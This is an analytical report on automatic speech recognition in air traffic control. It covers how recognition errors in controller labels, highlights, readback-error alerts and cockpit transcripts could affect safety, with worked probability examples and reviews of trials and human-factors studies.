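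One listed safeguard is the planning controller, who might notice the confusion. The Madrid simulation had no separate planning controller because each controller did both jobs, as is common at night. Another safeguard is to switch the system off if wrong highlights persist, which works only if the controller realises they are wrong.

The analysis is less consistent about highlights that follow the controller's own call. The workshop considered a wrong one negligible, but a more detailed list of causes in the same paper includes the possibility that it could confuse the controller and lead to a clearance for the wrong aircraft. The Madrid team had hoped that such highlights would help controllers confirm that they were addressing the right aircraft, but García and colleagues rejected this hypothesis. The controllers did not see the highlights as a safety tool and thought they would mainly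 help someone looking over the controller's shoulder, such as a trainee or the colleague about to take over.

### How a label error spreads

The main argument for the workshop's verdict is that readback, the radar picture and the monitoring tools remain in place, but some of these tools take their information from the label. *Cleared Flight Level (CFL)*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, explains how software uses the cleared level. Suppose one aircraft is climbing to flight level 200 while another flies 1,000 feet above that, at level 210. The climb might set off a short-term conflict alert, which warns when two aircraft are about to come too close. To avoid this nuisance alert, the software takes the cleared level into account and stays silent as long as the climbing aircraft complies with it. A warning about high ground can work the same way for descending aircraft.

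Now suppose the controller overlooks the second aircraft and clears the first to climb to 220, and the recogniser misses the clearance. If the label had changed to 220, a conflict detection tool could have warned the controller immediately. Because it still shows 200, the tool predicts that the aircraft will stop below the other one, and gives no warning until the aircraft has climbed through 200 and begun to lose the required separation. The collision avoidance equipment on board does not use the label, so it would still work.

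This requires both a bad clearance and a missing entry. About 2% of entries were missing at the end of the Vienna runs with pre-filling, so if the two failures were independent, roughly one bad clearance in fifty would go undetected by the tools in this way. They are probably not independent, because controllers are more likely to make slips and overlook gaps when they are busy. But with manual entry, 6% of entries were missing, so pre-filling gave the tools more complete data.

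Tools that compare the label with the aircraft's actual level catch some errors late. If the Lufthansa flight from the opening example is descending from 240 to 200 and its label shows 210, the software suppresses the alert because the aircraft is moving towards the level in the label. At 1,500 feet a minute, the discrepancy is exposed after two minutes, when the aircraft reaches 210.

A faster check compares the cleared level with the level the crew has selected on the autopilot, which many aircraft transmit automatically. The control centres in Zurich and Geneva have had an alert for mismatches since December 2013, according to SUST, the Swiss accident investigation body. The alert is mainly meant to catch pilots' mistakes, but it would also reveal the wrong label as soon as the crew selected 200.

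The controller then has to work out whether the label or the crew's selected level is wrong. The standard response in the SKYbrary article is to ask the crew to check the selected level and to repeat the cleared level to them. A controller who reads the cleared level from the label will say "two one zero" to a crew that had correctly selected 200. The recogniser's error then becomes a spoken clearance, which the pilot will follow. The safeguard works only if the controller remembers the original words or can listen to them again.

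A controller who takes over at a shift change has no memory of giving the earlier clearances. The label shows them what each aircraft is doing and what the previous controller planned. An error in the label that the previous controller could have noticed at a glance is therefore very hard for the new controller to detect from the screen.

### Is any hazard significant?

Safety experts have long disagreed about how much credit a risk assessment should give to warning systems. Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk*, criticises a European policy that required air traffic control to meet its safety target without counting last-resort warnings such as the short-term conflict alert. Eurocontrol's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* notes that questions from the industry had shown that the policy needed modifying.

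Even if Brooker is right, a warning that relies on the label should not count as independent protection against an error in that label. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes a conflict alert that reduces this dependence by also using the level selected in the cockpit, so it can respond to a dangerous climb before the climb begins. In the example above, the crew would select 220, and the software could detect the conflict even though the label still showed 200. Whether a wrong label is harmless therefore depends partly on which version of the alert a control centre has.

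Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that combining speech recognition with conflict detection or similar tools may require a detailed study of how they interact, which they did not do. They also did not assess long-term effects, which matter because, according to the hazard table, controllers will come to expect the system to find the calling aircraft and fill in the commands. The workshop judged that a system failure would then cause some extra workload, but after a year of use the failure might instead go unnoticed. The researchers say that the safety assessment must continue once the technology is in service, using data from real operations.

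The verdict is therefore reasonable for most label errors at a centre that compares labels with independent data, especially since manual labels contain more errors. It is unproven for labels that feed alerts without such a comparison. It is least convincing for a wrong highlight after a pilot's call, which can lead the controller to send a clearance to the wrong aircraft without the readback check catching the error. Neither trial shows how controllers react to this failure, because there were no wrong highlights in Madrid and the system in Vienna processed only the controllers' speech.

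### When an output is worth showing

The disagreement between ENAIRE's designers and its controllers can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an output is right. If the system shows nothing, the controller works by hand as before. Showing a correct output brings a benefit *B* compared with that, and showing a wrong one brings a cost *C*. On average, it is better to show the output when

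*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the system should show an output only when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The cost of a wrong output depends on whether the user catches it. Let *d* be the chance of that, *k* the effort of correcting the error and *H* the harm if it stays. The average cost is then

*C* = *dk* + (1 − *d*)*H*

In an illustrative case, a correct entry saves one unit of effort (*B* = 1), correcting a wrong one takes two (*k* = 2), and an uncaught error does harm worth 20 (*H* = 20). If controllers catch 90% of wrong outputs, *C* is 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 and the threshold is 3.8 / 4.8, or 0.79. If they catch only half, *C* is 1 + 10 = 11 and the threshold rises to 11 / 12, or 0.92. The lower catch rate is more realistic, since the Vienna controllers removed at most 56% of wrong values.

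The same numbers determine how many additional correct highlights would justify each wrong one. The minimum is 3.8 if controllers catch 90% of the wrong highlights, and 11 if they catch 50%. The Madrid system left 230 of the pilots' callsigns unmarked in the simulation. A looser rule that marked 150 of them correctly and 15 wrongly, a ratio of ten to one, would be worthwhile if controllers caught 90% of the wrong highlights, but not if they caught half.

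The threshold depends as much on the harm done by unnoticed wrong highlights as on the catch rate. If an unnoticed wrong highlight is ten times as harmful as a wrong label (*H* = 200), the threshold is 0.96 even when controllers catch 90%, and ENAIRE would be right to choose its strict rule over the looser one. The controllers' preference for the looser rule makes sense if wrong highlights are easy to spot or do little harm. The Madrid trial measured neither the catch rate nor the harm, so its results can't settle which side was right.

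Reliance can also lower the threshold. The benefit *B* includes avoiding the risk that the controller forgets to make an entry by hand, and this risk grows as controllers get used to the system doing it. If *B* rises from 1 to 3 while controllers still catch half of the wrong outputs, the threshold falls from 0.92 to 11 / 14, or 0.79. Wrong outputs do more harm when users stop checking what appears, as do missing outputs when users stop noticing gaps. A designer would need separate catch rates for the two, which the Vienna figures provide only roughly.

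The rule applies to each output, not to average accuracy. A system that gets 97% of its displayed commands right may still show some that have only an even chance of being right, and it would be better to hide those. To identify them, the system needs realistic confidence values, so that about nine in ten outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. This has to be true for each group of speakers, since a recogniser trained mostly on Spanish voices could be overconfident about an Emirates crew.

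A display could also show uncertain outputs and mark them as uncertain. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues suggest a different colour for highlights with lower confidence. With the values above, an output that is 85% likely to be right should stay hidden if controllers catch half of the errors, but it would be worth showing if the colour made them check carefully enough to catch 90%. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues do not report testing whether the colour has that effect.

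## Readback-error alerts: false alarms and missed errors

A readback-error alert warns the controller when software detects a difference between the clearance and the pilot's readback. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021) set out the idea for HAAWAII, a European research project led by DLR, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*. They warned that if too many alerts are false, the controller "will most likely start to ignore" them. When the project later ran its software on real recordings from Iceland, two in three alerts were false. The tests did not measure how controllers would respond to the alerts, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of warning.

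Alerts could help controllers catch the readback errors they miss. Studies from the early 1990s, cited by Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, found that en-route controllers caught 90% of readback errors, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers 50%. In *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, Jameel and Helmke (2023) put the error rate at 1–4% of readbacks and the share of errors that controllers miss at 40–60%.

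### What one misheard digit does

The software turns the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback into commands and compares their callsigns, command types and values. Comparing the words directly would not work, because a pilot may correctly read back the frequency "one one nine decimal eight" as "nineteen eight".

Suppose the controller clears a Lufthansa flight to level 200 and the pilot reads back 200. If the recogniser transcribes the pilot's "two zero zero" as "two one zero", the controller gets a false alert. If the pilot says 210 and the recogniser transcribes it as 200, the two commands match and the controller gets no alert. A wrongly transcribed digit in the controller's own transmission can cause either error, so the software has to transcribe both speakers correctly.

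Pilots also shorten their readbacks. *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication*, by Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, gives an example in which the pilot says only "one hundred roger", and the software needs the preceding clearance to work out who answered and whether 100 is a heading or a level. But if the software also used the clearance to settle an unclear digit, it would favour the expected value and hide readback errors it is meant to detect.

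Some alerts are correct under the rules but not useful. Pilots left out the unit, such as "flight level" or "knots", in 26% to 42% of the transmissions that Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues analysed. The project had agreed with the international controllers' federation to count a missing unit as a readback error, but the analysis showed that this would produce at least one alert a minute.

### How many alerts are real

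Let *b* be the share of readbacks that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that the software detects, and *f* the share of correct readbacks that set off an alert anyway. Real alerts then make up *bd* of all readbacks and false ones (1 − *b*)*f*, so

share of alerts that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the software checks 10,000 readbacks, with *b* = 1% and *d* = 50%. It detects 50 of the 100 errors. If *f* is 1%, it also raises 99 false alerts on the 9,900 correct readbacks, so only about one alert in three is real. If *f* is 0.1%, there are about 10 false alerts, and five in six alerts are real. Because errors are so rare, even a low false-alert rate can produce more false alerts than real ones.

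Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues define "false alarm rate" differently, as the share of alerts that are false. The project's targets were a false alarm rate of no more than 10% and detection of at least half of all readback errors. If 2% of readbacks are wrong, a system that just meets both targets would raise a false alert on 0.11% of correct readbacks, or about one in 880. At the Vienna trial's pace of about 456 commands an hour, that would be roughly one false alert every two hours.

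No recogniser was close to this in 2021. In one of the best results on real recordings, the software recognised 92% of controllers' commands correctly and 0.6% incorrectly. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues combined these rates with assumed rates of 85% and 2% for pilots. If recognition fails independently for controllers and pilots, the software gets both the command and the readback right in 78% of cases and at least one wrong in 2.6%, which makes 62% of alerts false. An earlier tower prototype would have flagged one readback in ten, with more than 80% of those alerts false.

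The same calculation supports a cautious system. With wrong recognitions at 0.1%, cutting the share of exchanges recognised correctly from 98% to 50% raises the share of false alerts only from 4.8% to 8.9%. Raising wrong recognitions from 0.1% to 0.6% raises it from 4.8% to 23.1%. Much as ENAIRE's designers preferred no highlight in case of doubt, Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues therefore prefer no alert, although the system then misses more errors. They suggest, for example, running several recognisers and alerting only if all agree.

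### What the software found in Iceland

In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues ran the finished software on 7.7 hours of speech, excluding silences, from Iceland's control centre. The recordings contained about 2,200 conversations and 87 readback errors. The best version, which combined hand-written rules with a neural network, detected 71 of the errors and raised 145 false alerts.

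The software detected 82% of the errors, easily meeting the target, but 67% of its alerts were false. The 82% may be too high, because the researchers first searched the conversations automatically for possible errors and then checked the candidates by hand. Any error the automatic search missed would not be among the 87.

Even with perfect transcripts, the rule-based version raised 113 false alerts, often because it misinterpreted the words, so better speech recognition alone would not have solved the problem. In one case, it failed to extract a time restriction from a controller's climb clearance, then handled the pilot's matching readback differently. When it was given hand-written commands instead of interpreting the transcripts itself, the false alerts fell to 19.

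The project also staged a test in May 2022, in which six Icelandic controllers played both controller and pilot. The software again detected 82% of the errors, but this time only 13% of the alerts were false. (The paper's abstract gives 80% and 11%.) The share of false alerts was lower because 51 of the 76 exchanges contained an error by design, leaving only 25 correct readbacks that could trigger a false alert. Six of them did, or 24%. If that rate held in normal traffic with 2% errors, more than nine alerts in ten would be false. Normal traffic should be easier, since the staged readbacks were deliberately difficult, but the 13% can't be used to predict the share of false alerts controllers would see.

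| Case | Readbacks with an error (*b*) | Errors detected (*d*) | Correct readbacks that set off an alert (*f*) | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project target | 2% | 50% | 0.11% | 10% |
| Estimate from 2021 | 2% | 78% | 2.6% | 62% |
| Icelandic recordings | 4% | 82% | 6.9% | 67% |
| Same recordings, commands written by hand | 4% | 97% | 0.9% | 18% |
| Staged test | 67% | 82% | 24% | 13% |

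(For the Icelandic recordings, *b* and *f* count each conversation as one readback.)

*Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, a European Union summary of the project on CORDIS, gives a detection rate above 80% and a false alarm rate below 20%. Those figures are consistent with the results from the staged test and the hand-written commands, but not with those from the software working on real radio by itself.

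More recent software uses large language models. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a small classifier that also recognises exchanges outside the known types. On partly synthetic dialogues, the system classified 91.05% of exchanges correctly and proposed the right correction for 96.63% of faulty readbacks. These are good results, but accuracy is a poor guide to false alerts when errors are rare. In 1,000 real exchanges with 20 errors, software that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate. An accuracy of 91% would mean about 90 mistakes, and if most of these were false alerts, they would far outnumber the correct ones.

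### Real alerts that tell the controller nothing

Even a correct alert may flag a harmless error. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues point out that a pilot who reads back a wrong frequency will usually correct the mistake or call again, and a controller may accept a small difference in speed. A wrong level or a left turn instead of a right one needs immediate action. About half of the 87 Icelandic errors were missing readbacks, and only 12% were classed simply as wrong readbacks. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues say that someone must decide which errors deserve an alert before anyone can judge whether 67% is too high.

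Many other alerts would flag errors the controller had already noticed. In the example with 10,000 readbacks and *f* = 0.1%, the software raises 60 alerts, 50 of them real. If the software and the controller miss errors independently, an en-route controller who catches 90% of errors by ear would already know about 45 of those 50. Only 5 of the 60 alerts would identify an error the controller had missed, compared with 25 of 60 for an approach controller who catches half of the errors.

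If the software waited a few seconds before alerting, it could drop the alert when it recognised the controller's correction. The en-route controller would then get 5 useful alerts out of 15, and the approach controller 25 out of 35. The HAAWAII design instead shows a yellow light immediately and turns it red if no correction follows. This gives the controller more time to act on a real error than waiting would, but it keeps the redundant early warnings.

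### Acting on an alert and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means taking fewer precautions while it is silent. A controller complies by asking the pilot to confirm the level after an alert, and relies on the software by listening less closely to readbacks in the expectation that it will flag any error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that, in theory, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are real, and reliance only on how often silence is right. False alarms would then reduce compliance, and missed errors would reduce reliance.

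Both matter for how many readback errors survive. If the controller catches a share *h* by ear and acts on a share *a* of the real alerts for the rest, then, assuming independence,

share of errors left = (1 − *h*)(1 − *ad*)

With a detection rate *d* of 50%, an en-route controller who catches 90% of errors by ear and acts on every alert misses 5% instead of 10%. Acting on only half of the alerts leaves 7.5% missed. If the controller listens less closely because of the alerts and catches only 80% by ear, 10% are missed again, even if the controller acts on every alert. An approach controller who catches 50% by ear would have to stop catching any errors by ear before the benefit disappeared. At the 82% detection rate measured in Iceland, the en-route controller's own catch rate could fall to about 44% before more errors were missed than without the alert.

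Controllers will learn little from experience about the danger of relying on the software to catch errors. In the example, 99% of readbacks are correct, so when the software gives no alert, the readback is correct 99.5% of the time, even though the software misses half of the errors. Most missed errors also have no visible consequence. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues cite a calculation of one runway incursion for every 407,000 readback errors, so a controller could stop listening carefully for months before anything went wrong.

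In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people learn about every miss. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid, while others had a perfect alarm, an alarm with many false alerts or one that missed most failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect, and after each trial the screen showed whether their answer was right. Those whose alarm missed 32 of 40 failures caught 95% of the failures it missed. Controllers seem unlikely to do as well when a readback alert fails to appear, because nobody tells them about the errors it missed.

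Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Students who received 32 false alerts among 72 responded to 93% of the real ones, compared with 96% for those with the perfect alarm. But they steered much worse than that group even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge.

Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether the digit was there. The students relied on the green cue when 95% of red cues were right, but not when only 75% were, although the green cue was right 90% of the time in both cases. Their response to the red cue did not clearly depend on how often the green cue was wrong.

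If controllers react like these students, they would at least not be tempted to stop listening while most alerts were false, but the temptation would grow as the alerts improved. The comparison is loose because half of the images contained the digit, whereas only a few readbacks in a hundred contain an error. Experimental results also differ on whether missed errors or false alarms do more damage. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) tested air traffic controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft, and found a marginal trend towards worse performance when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms.

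### Do controllers ignore alerts that cry wolf?

People may stop responding to an alarm after many false ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect among working controllers, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, and how quickly. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to true ones, and they did not respond later or lose separation more often. "Cry-wolf appeared to be absent", the researchers write. Controllers had often acted before the alert.

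The comparison covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. Radar tracks also show only what the aircraft did, so they look the same whether the controller ignored an alert or checked it and rightly decided to do nothing.

Voice recordings fill part of this gap. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied 607 conflict alerts after incidents in which American controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Controllers took no action on 62% of the alerts in en-route centres and 44% in facilities around airports. None of these cases led to an operational error, so the inaction may not reflect a cry-wolf effect. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of the alerts gave no useful information. They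 warn that so many could make controllers less sensitive to real ones, which is consistent with their figures but not demonstrated by them.

The size of the problem depends on what counts as a bad alert. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the nuisance share at 62% and 44%, the same as the share of alerts that received no response. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace, warns that frequent false alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms with the same sound. Giving readback alerts their own sound would avoid this particular problem.

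Controllers in a simulation also kept using an unreliable tool when they found it helpful. In *Evaluations of Conflict Probe Alert Reliability Requirements*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) gave eight controllers a tool that predicts conflicts, but technical problems made its alerts less reliable than planned. Controllers used the tool when it was on the radar controller's own display, and their performance improved. But they complained that there were too many yellow alerts, and Willems and colleagues expect a version with only red alerts to work well. Controllers could have the same complaint about the yellow light in the HAAWAII design.

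Student pilots did behave as the cry-wolf theory predicts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, they complied less as false alerts increased, while their performance on a flying task improved. Ignoring a poor alarm can be a sensible way to save attention. Working controllers may respond differently because they have more experience, because the stakes are higher, or because they see most conflicts coming on the radar and can judge an alert at a glance.

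The last explanation counts against readback alerts, because the radar picture is still there after a conflict alert but a readback is over in a few seconds. The HAAWAII design lets the controller click on the warning to see the text, but that text comes from the recogniser that may have caused the false alert. To check the alert, the controller has to remember the pilot's words, replay them or ask again. Every false alert then leads to a radio call or a decision to take the risk. A controller who has made several unnecessary calls has more reason to ignore the next alert than one who only had to look at the radar. The finding by Wickens and colleagues therefore makes a sharp drop in compliance less certain, but it does not show that controllers would tolerate alerts of which two in three are false.

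### Measuring the response to a readback alert

The staged test in Iceland could not settle this, because the controllers only voiced the exchanges and had no traffic to manage while deciding whether to trust an alert. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues say human-in-the-loop simulations are still necessary. CORDIS mentions planned trials with controllers from NATS, the British air traffic control provider, and a demonstration in Isavia's operational environment.

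Such a trial would have to measure separately how often controllers act on real alerts and how often they catch errors the software misses. Natural errors would be too rare for the second measurement. In 14 hours at the Vienna pace, a 1% error rate would produce about 64 readback errors, and software with 50% detection would miss 32 of them. Simulation pilots could instead read back wrong values on purpose, in runs with and without the alert system, while the experimenters suppressed some alerts. If controllers caught fewer of the unflagged errors with the system than without it, they would have begun to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the readback was correct.

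## Transcripts in the cockpit

When a controller overlooks a wrong label, the pilot still acts on the spoken clearance. A transcript in the cockpit weakens this protection, because the person flying the aircraft may act on the recogniser's output instead. Several companies offer or are developing such transcripts, mostly for pilots of small private aircraft. No experiment was found in which pilots flew with transcripts containing errors, whether made by the recogniser or inserted by researchers. The closest evidence comes from studies of text messages sent by air traffic control, which contained no recognition errors.

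### From DragonFly to the iPad

The business jet maker Gulfstream applied for a patent on a cockpit transcription system in 2015. *Aircraft and Instrumentation System for Voice Transcription of Radio Communications* (Gaston and Ward, 2016) describes software that displays radio calls as text and can highlight those addressed to the aircraft's own callsign. The software can also use the aircraft's position and flight plan to work out which waypoint or airport the controller probably named. Bajaj and Majumdar (2014), in *Aviation Safety*, proposed adding machine translation, partly because crews cannot follow the traffic around them when controllers speak to other pilots in a local language.

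According to the news site The Air Current, Airbus tried speech recognition on its DragonFly demonstrator, an A350-1000. The system transcribed the recorded weather and runway information that airports broadcast. It also transcribed the controller's taxi instructions and drew them on an airport map in the cockpit, which could help prevent aircraft from entering a runway without permission.

This map resembles the one Frankfurt's apron controllers used, but an error on it could do more harm, because the crew might follow the wrong route. For example, if the recogniser misses an instruction to hold short of a runway, the line on the map might continue across the runway. The crew has to read that instruction back, so the controller could still notice if they left it out.

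Private pilots can already buy transcription for an iPad. *Appareo launches innovative Stratus app*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes an early version, still in beta testing, that Appareo released in May 2020 as part of its Stratus Insight app. The app takes sound from the pilot's headset through a cable and shows the text above a control for replaying the recording. Another app, ATIS Relay, doesn't transcribe clearances, only the recorded airport information, which pilots can usually listen to again if the text looks wrong.

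ForeFlight Mobile, a much more widely known app that pilots use for charts and flight planning, will soon offer transcripts too. Jeppesen ForeFlight said in November 2026 that it had begun to add them. Daleo reports in *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile* (2026) that the speech model, Zee, comes from Archer Aviation, which develops electric air taxis. Archer trained it on more than 100,000 hours of radio traffic, according to AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026). It will run on the iPad without a connection and keep a log, so pilots can check a clearance against the text "instead of memory".

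### What the makers tell pilots about errors

The maker of PilotGPT, a transcription app, is the most open of these companies. The app is still in beta because "almost right" is not enough in aviation. The company reports accuracy of about 40% in late 2025, 60% in January 2026 and 80% in spring 2026, and aims for about 95% by the end of 2026. Human reviewers correct the transcripts before the company uses them for training.

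PilotGPT publishes these percentages without defining accuracy. If 95% refers to whole transmissions, one in twenty contains an error. If it refers to single words and each word fails independently, a ten-word clearance is transcribed correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Errors tend to cluster in noisy transmissions, so the real figure would be higher, but a pilot can't tell by how much.

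Archer describes Zee as accurate enough for operations, but neither company has published an accuracy figure. AIN reports that Jeppesen ForeFlight is still measuring how the model performs on real radio recordings and that the companies expect to give more details in early 2027. The companies say pilots make readback errors in more than 25% of transmissions with four or more instructions. Such transmissions are also hard for a recogniser. If it got each instruction right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a four-instruction transmission entirely right only about 89% of the time.

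Appareo's *ATC Radio Transcription & Playback is available with Stratus Insight* (2020) explains that radio speech is hard to recognise because controllers talk fast, the signal is noisy and place names are unusual, but it gives no accuracy figure. The current App Store listing, Appareo's *Stratus Insight EFB*, says pilots can receive clearances "without needing to write them down" and does not mention errors.

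Appareo's software also tidies the text, which makes it easier to read but can hide signs of a mistake. Controllers sometimes state an altitude twice, as in "one zero, ten thousand", which the software displays as 10,000. If the recogniser returned "one one, ten thousand", a word-for-word transcript would show the pilot that something was wrong, but a display showing only 10,000 or 11,000 would hide the mismatch.

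In the Gulfstream design, tidying the transcript could change the altitude in a clearance even if the recogniser got every word right. Gaston and Ward suggest that the software might replace "5000" with "FL50" if the user prefers flight levels. But pilots measure flight levels against a standard air pressure and altitudes against the local pressure. When the local pressure is 20 hectopascals below standard, flight level 50 is more than 500 feet lower than an altitude of 5,000 feet.

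### Why a data link message is different

Controllers can send some clearances as text over a digital connection called data link. The controller selects a prepared message, and that same message appears on the crew's screen. If it reads 3,000 feet, the aircraft is cleared to 3,000 feet, even if the controller meant 4,000. The pilot accepts the clearance by pressing a button marked WILCO, for "will comply".

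A transcript is only a copy of a clearance and can be wrong. If the controller says 4,000 and the app shows 3,000, the clearance is 4,000, and the controller does not know what is on the pilot's screen. A pilot can rely on the text of a data link message unless the controller cancels or changes it, but spoken words always take precedence over a transcript, and a pilot who is unsure of them has to ask.

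Pilots may soon see both kinds of text in the same app. In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a trial at Houston-area airports in which pilots request departure clearances through ForeFlight or Garmin apps. It has since extended the trial to other airports and, according to the FAA's *Mobile Clearance*, plans to move to full deployment in early 2027. The FAA expects the digital clearances to reduce readback errors. A pilot could therefore receive a departure clearance as authoritative text and, minutes later, read a fallible transcript of a climb clearance on the same iPad. If the two look alike, the pilot may trust the transcript too much because the departure clearance was reliable.

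### Experiments in which the text was right

*NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm* (Lennertz, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2012) describes an FAA-sponsored experiment in which 32 pilots each flew a Cessna 172 training device alone. The pilots were 19 to 28 years old, spoke English as their first language and had an average of 554 flying hours. Each flew two half-hour flights and received 14 data link messages per flight on a tablet strapped to one leg. On one of the flights, a synthetic voice also read the messages aloud.

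Hearing the messages as well as reading them seemed to help. One message told pilots to climb to 3,000 feet when they reached a particular radio beacon. With text alone, seven pilots got this wrong, either by climbing immediately or by not climbing at the beacon. With text and speech, two did. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Lennertz and colleagues argue that a pilot is unlikely to both misread and mishear a message. This is a good argument for presenting a correct message in two ways, but it is weaker for transcripts. The pilot and the speech recogniser receive the same radio signal, so one burst of noise can cause both to get an altitude wrong.

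On one of the two flights in the experiment, voice and text conflicted. A recorded controller told the pilot to stay at 3,000 feet and disregard a message to descend to 2,000, which appeared 30 seconds later. The pilot was supposed to acknowledge the spoken instruction and then answer "unable" to the text. Ten of the 32 pilots made a mistake, four of the 16 who had text alone and six of the 16 who also had synthetic speech. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much.

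Some of the ten only failed to acknowledge the controller by voice. Six, three in each group, responded wrongly to the text, and some of these accepted the cancelled descent. Nearly one pilot in five therefore mishandled a message that a controller had told them to ignore half a minute earlier. A wrong transcript would come without such a warning. But pilots had more reason to follow a data link message than they would a transcript, because they knew the message was normally a real clearance.

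Lennertz and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Logsdon that is closer to a test with planted errors. Pilots received faulty clearances, such as an instruction to climb to a level below the aircraft. They accepted these more often when they could load the clearance into the flight computer automatically than when they had to enter it by hand. The Hungarian tower controllers in Norway similarly felt that entering a clearance themselves was a way of checking it. But Logsdon's pilots had to spot an instruction that made no sense, whereas a wrong altitude in a transcript will often be plausible.

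*Comparison of Voice and Text ATC Communications in the Cockpit* (Cummings, 2013) found that pilots gave better readbacks, judged by speed and accuracy, with voice and text than with voice alone, whether or not English was their second language. The 40 pilots, half of whom had learned English as a second language, responded to 20 clearances taken from real radio traffic while flying en-route and approach manoeuvres. They received ten clearances by voice alone and ten by voice and text. Text might be especially useful to pilots who find English on the radio difficult, but the second-language pilots did not differ significantly from the others. With 20 pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

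The readback scores can't show how the text helped. A pilot who used it to understand the controller would do well, and so would one who simply read it aloud. With a faulty transcript, the first pilot might notice the error, but the second would repeat it to the controller.

Experiments at Wright State University are more relevant to DragonFly's map. *DataComm* (Gallimore, Shingledecker and Tsang, 2013) compared data link clearances shown as text with clearances shown as text and graphics. According to the fitted trend lines, pilots needed about 6 seconds to interpret a one-element clearance in either format. For six elements, they needed about 19 seconds with text alone and 11 with graphics added. Pilots also made more errors with longer clearances and fewer with graphics. In a further comparison, they took 34 seconds to respond correctly to a clearance with a text-based interface and 20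 seconds with a graphic one.

These results support drawing a long taxi clearance on a map, provided the drawing is right. Pilots would presumably grasp a wrong route just as quickly. A garbled phrase in a written transcript can alert the reader, but a line on a map looks just as clean when the words behind it were unclear.

### When the controller says 4,000 and the screen shows 3,000

Suppose an approach controller clears a Cessna to descend to 4,000 feet. The table shows how a transcript could mislead the pilot or correct a misunderstanding.

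| The pilot heard | The screen shows | The pilot reads back | Who can still catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | The pilot, by comparing the text with what the controller said |
| No clear number | 3,000 | 3,000 | The controller, by listening to the readback |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | The controller, by listening to the readback |
| 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | The pilot, by reading the screen, or the controller |

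In the first case, the transcript can still mislead a pilot who heard the clearance correctly. A pilot who notices the conflict straight away can ignore the text or ask the controller to confirm, which takes one radio call. But pilots usually read a clearance back at once and may not look at the transcript until later. If the pilot is busy for a minute and is no longer sure of the altitude, they may check the log, see the incorrect 3,000 and continue descending to it.

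By then, neither the readback nor the controller's label can expose the error, because both are correct. The first outward sign comes when the aircraft descends through 4,000 feet. At 500 feet a minute, it will be 250 feet too low half a minute later. The controller may see this on the radar, or a warning tool may detect it. A tool that compares the cleared level with the one selected in the cockpit could react sooner, but many small aircraft do not transmit the selected level.

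In the second case, the pilot missed the number and reads back "three thousand" from the screen. This is safer in one respect, because the controller hears the wrong altitude before the aircraft reaches 4,000 feet, but the controller may not notice the error. In the studies from the early 1990s, approach controllers caught only half of readback errors.

When the pilot and the recogniser both take "four" for "three", the screen seems to confirm what the pilot heard. An unsure pilot who might have asked the controller to repeat the altitude now has a reason not to. In the last case the transcript is right and the pilot is wrong, which is the situation the makers have in mind. The overall effect on safety depends on how often each case occurs and what pilots do when the text disagrees with their memory, and neither is known. The simulation pilots' correction rate of about 73% doesn't answer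 either question, since those pilots had a different task and little training.

A transcript can also show the correct altitude from a clearance meant for another aircraft. Gaston and Ward want their software to recognise shortened and altered callsigns, so that "Two Sugar Pop" would count as a match for November 532SP. This is useful because controllers do shorten callsigns, but it could also match a clearance to the wrong aircraft. Pilots already make this mistake themselves. In the experiment by Lennertz and colleagues, they responded to calls for a similar callsign seven times with text alone and seven times with text and speech. A transcript that highlighted such a call would give pilots more reason to believe it was for them.

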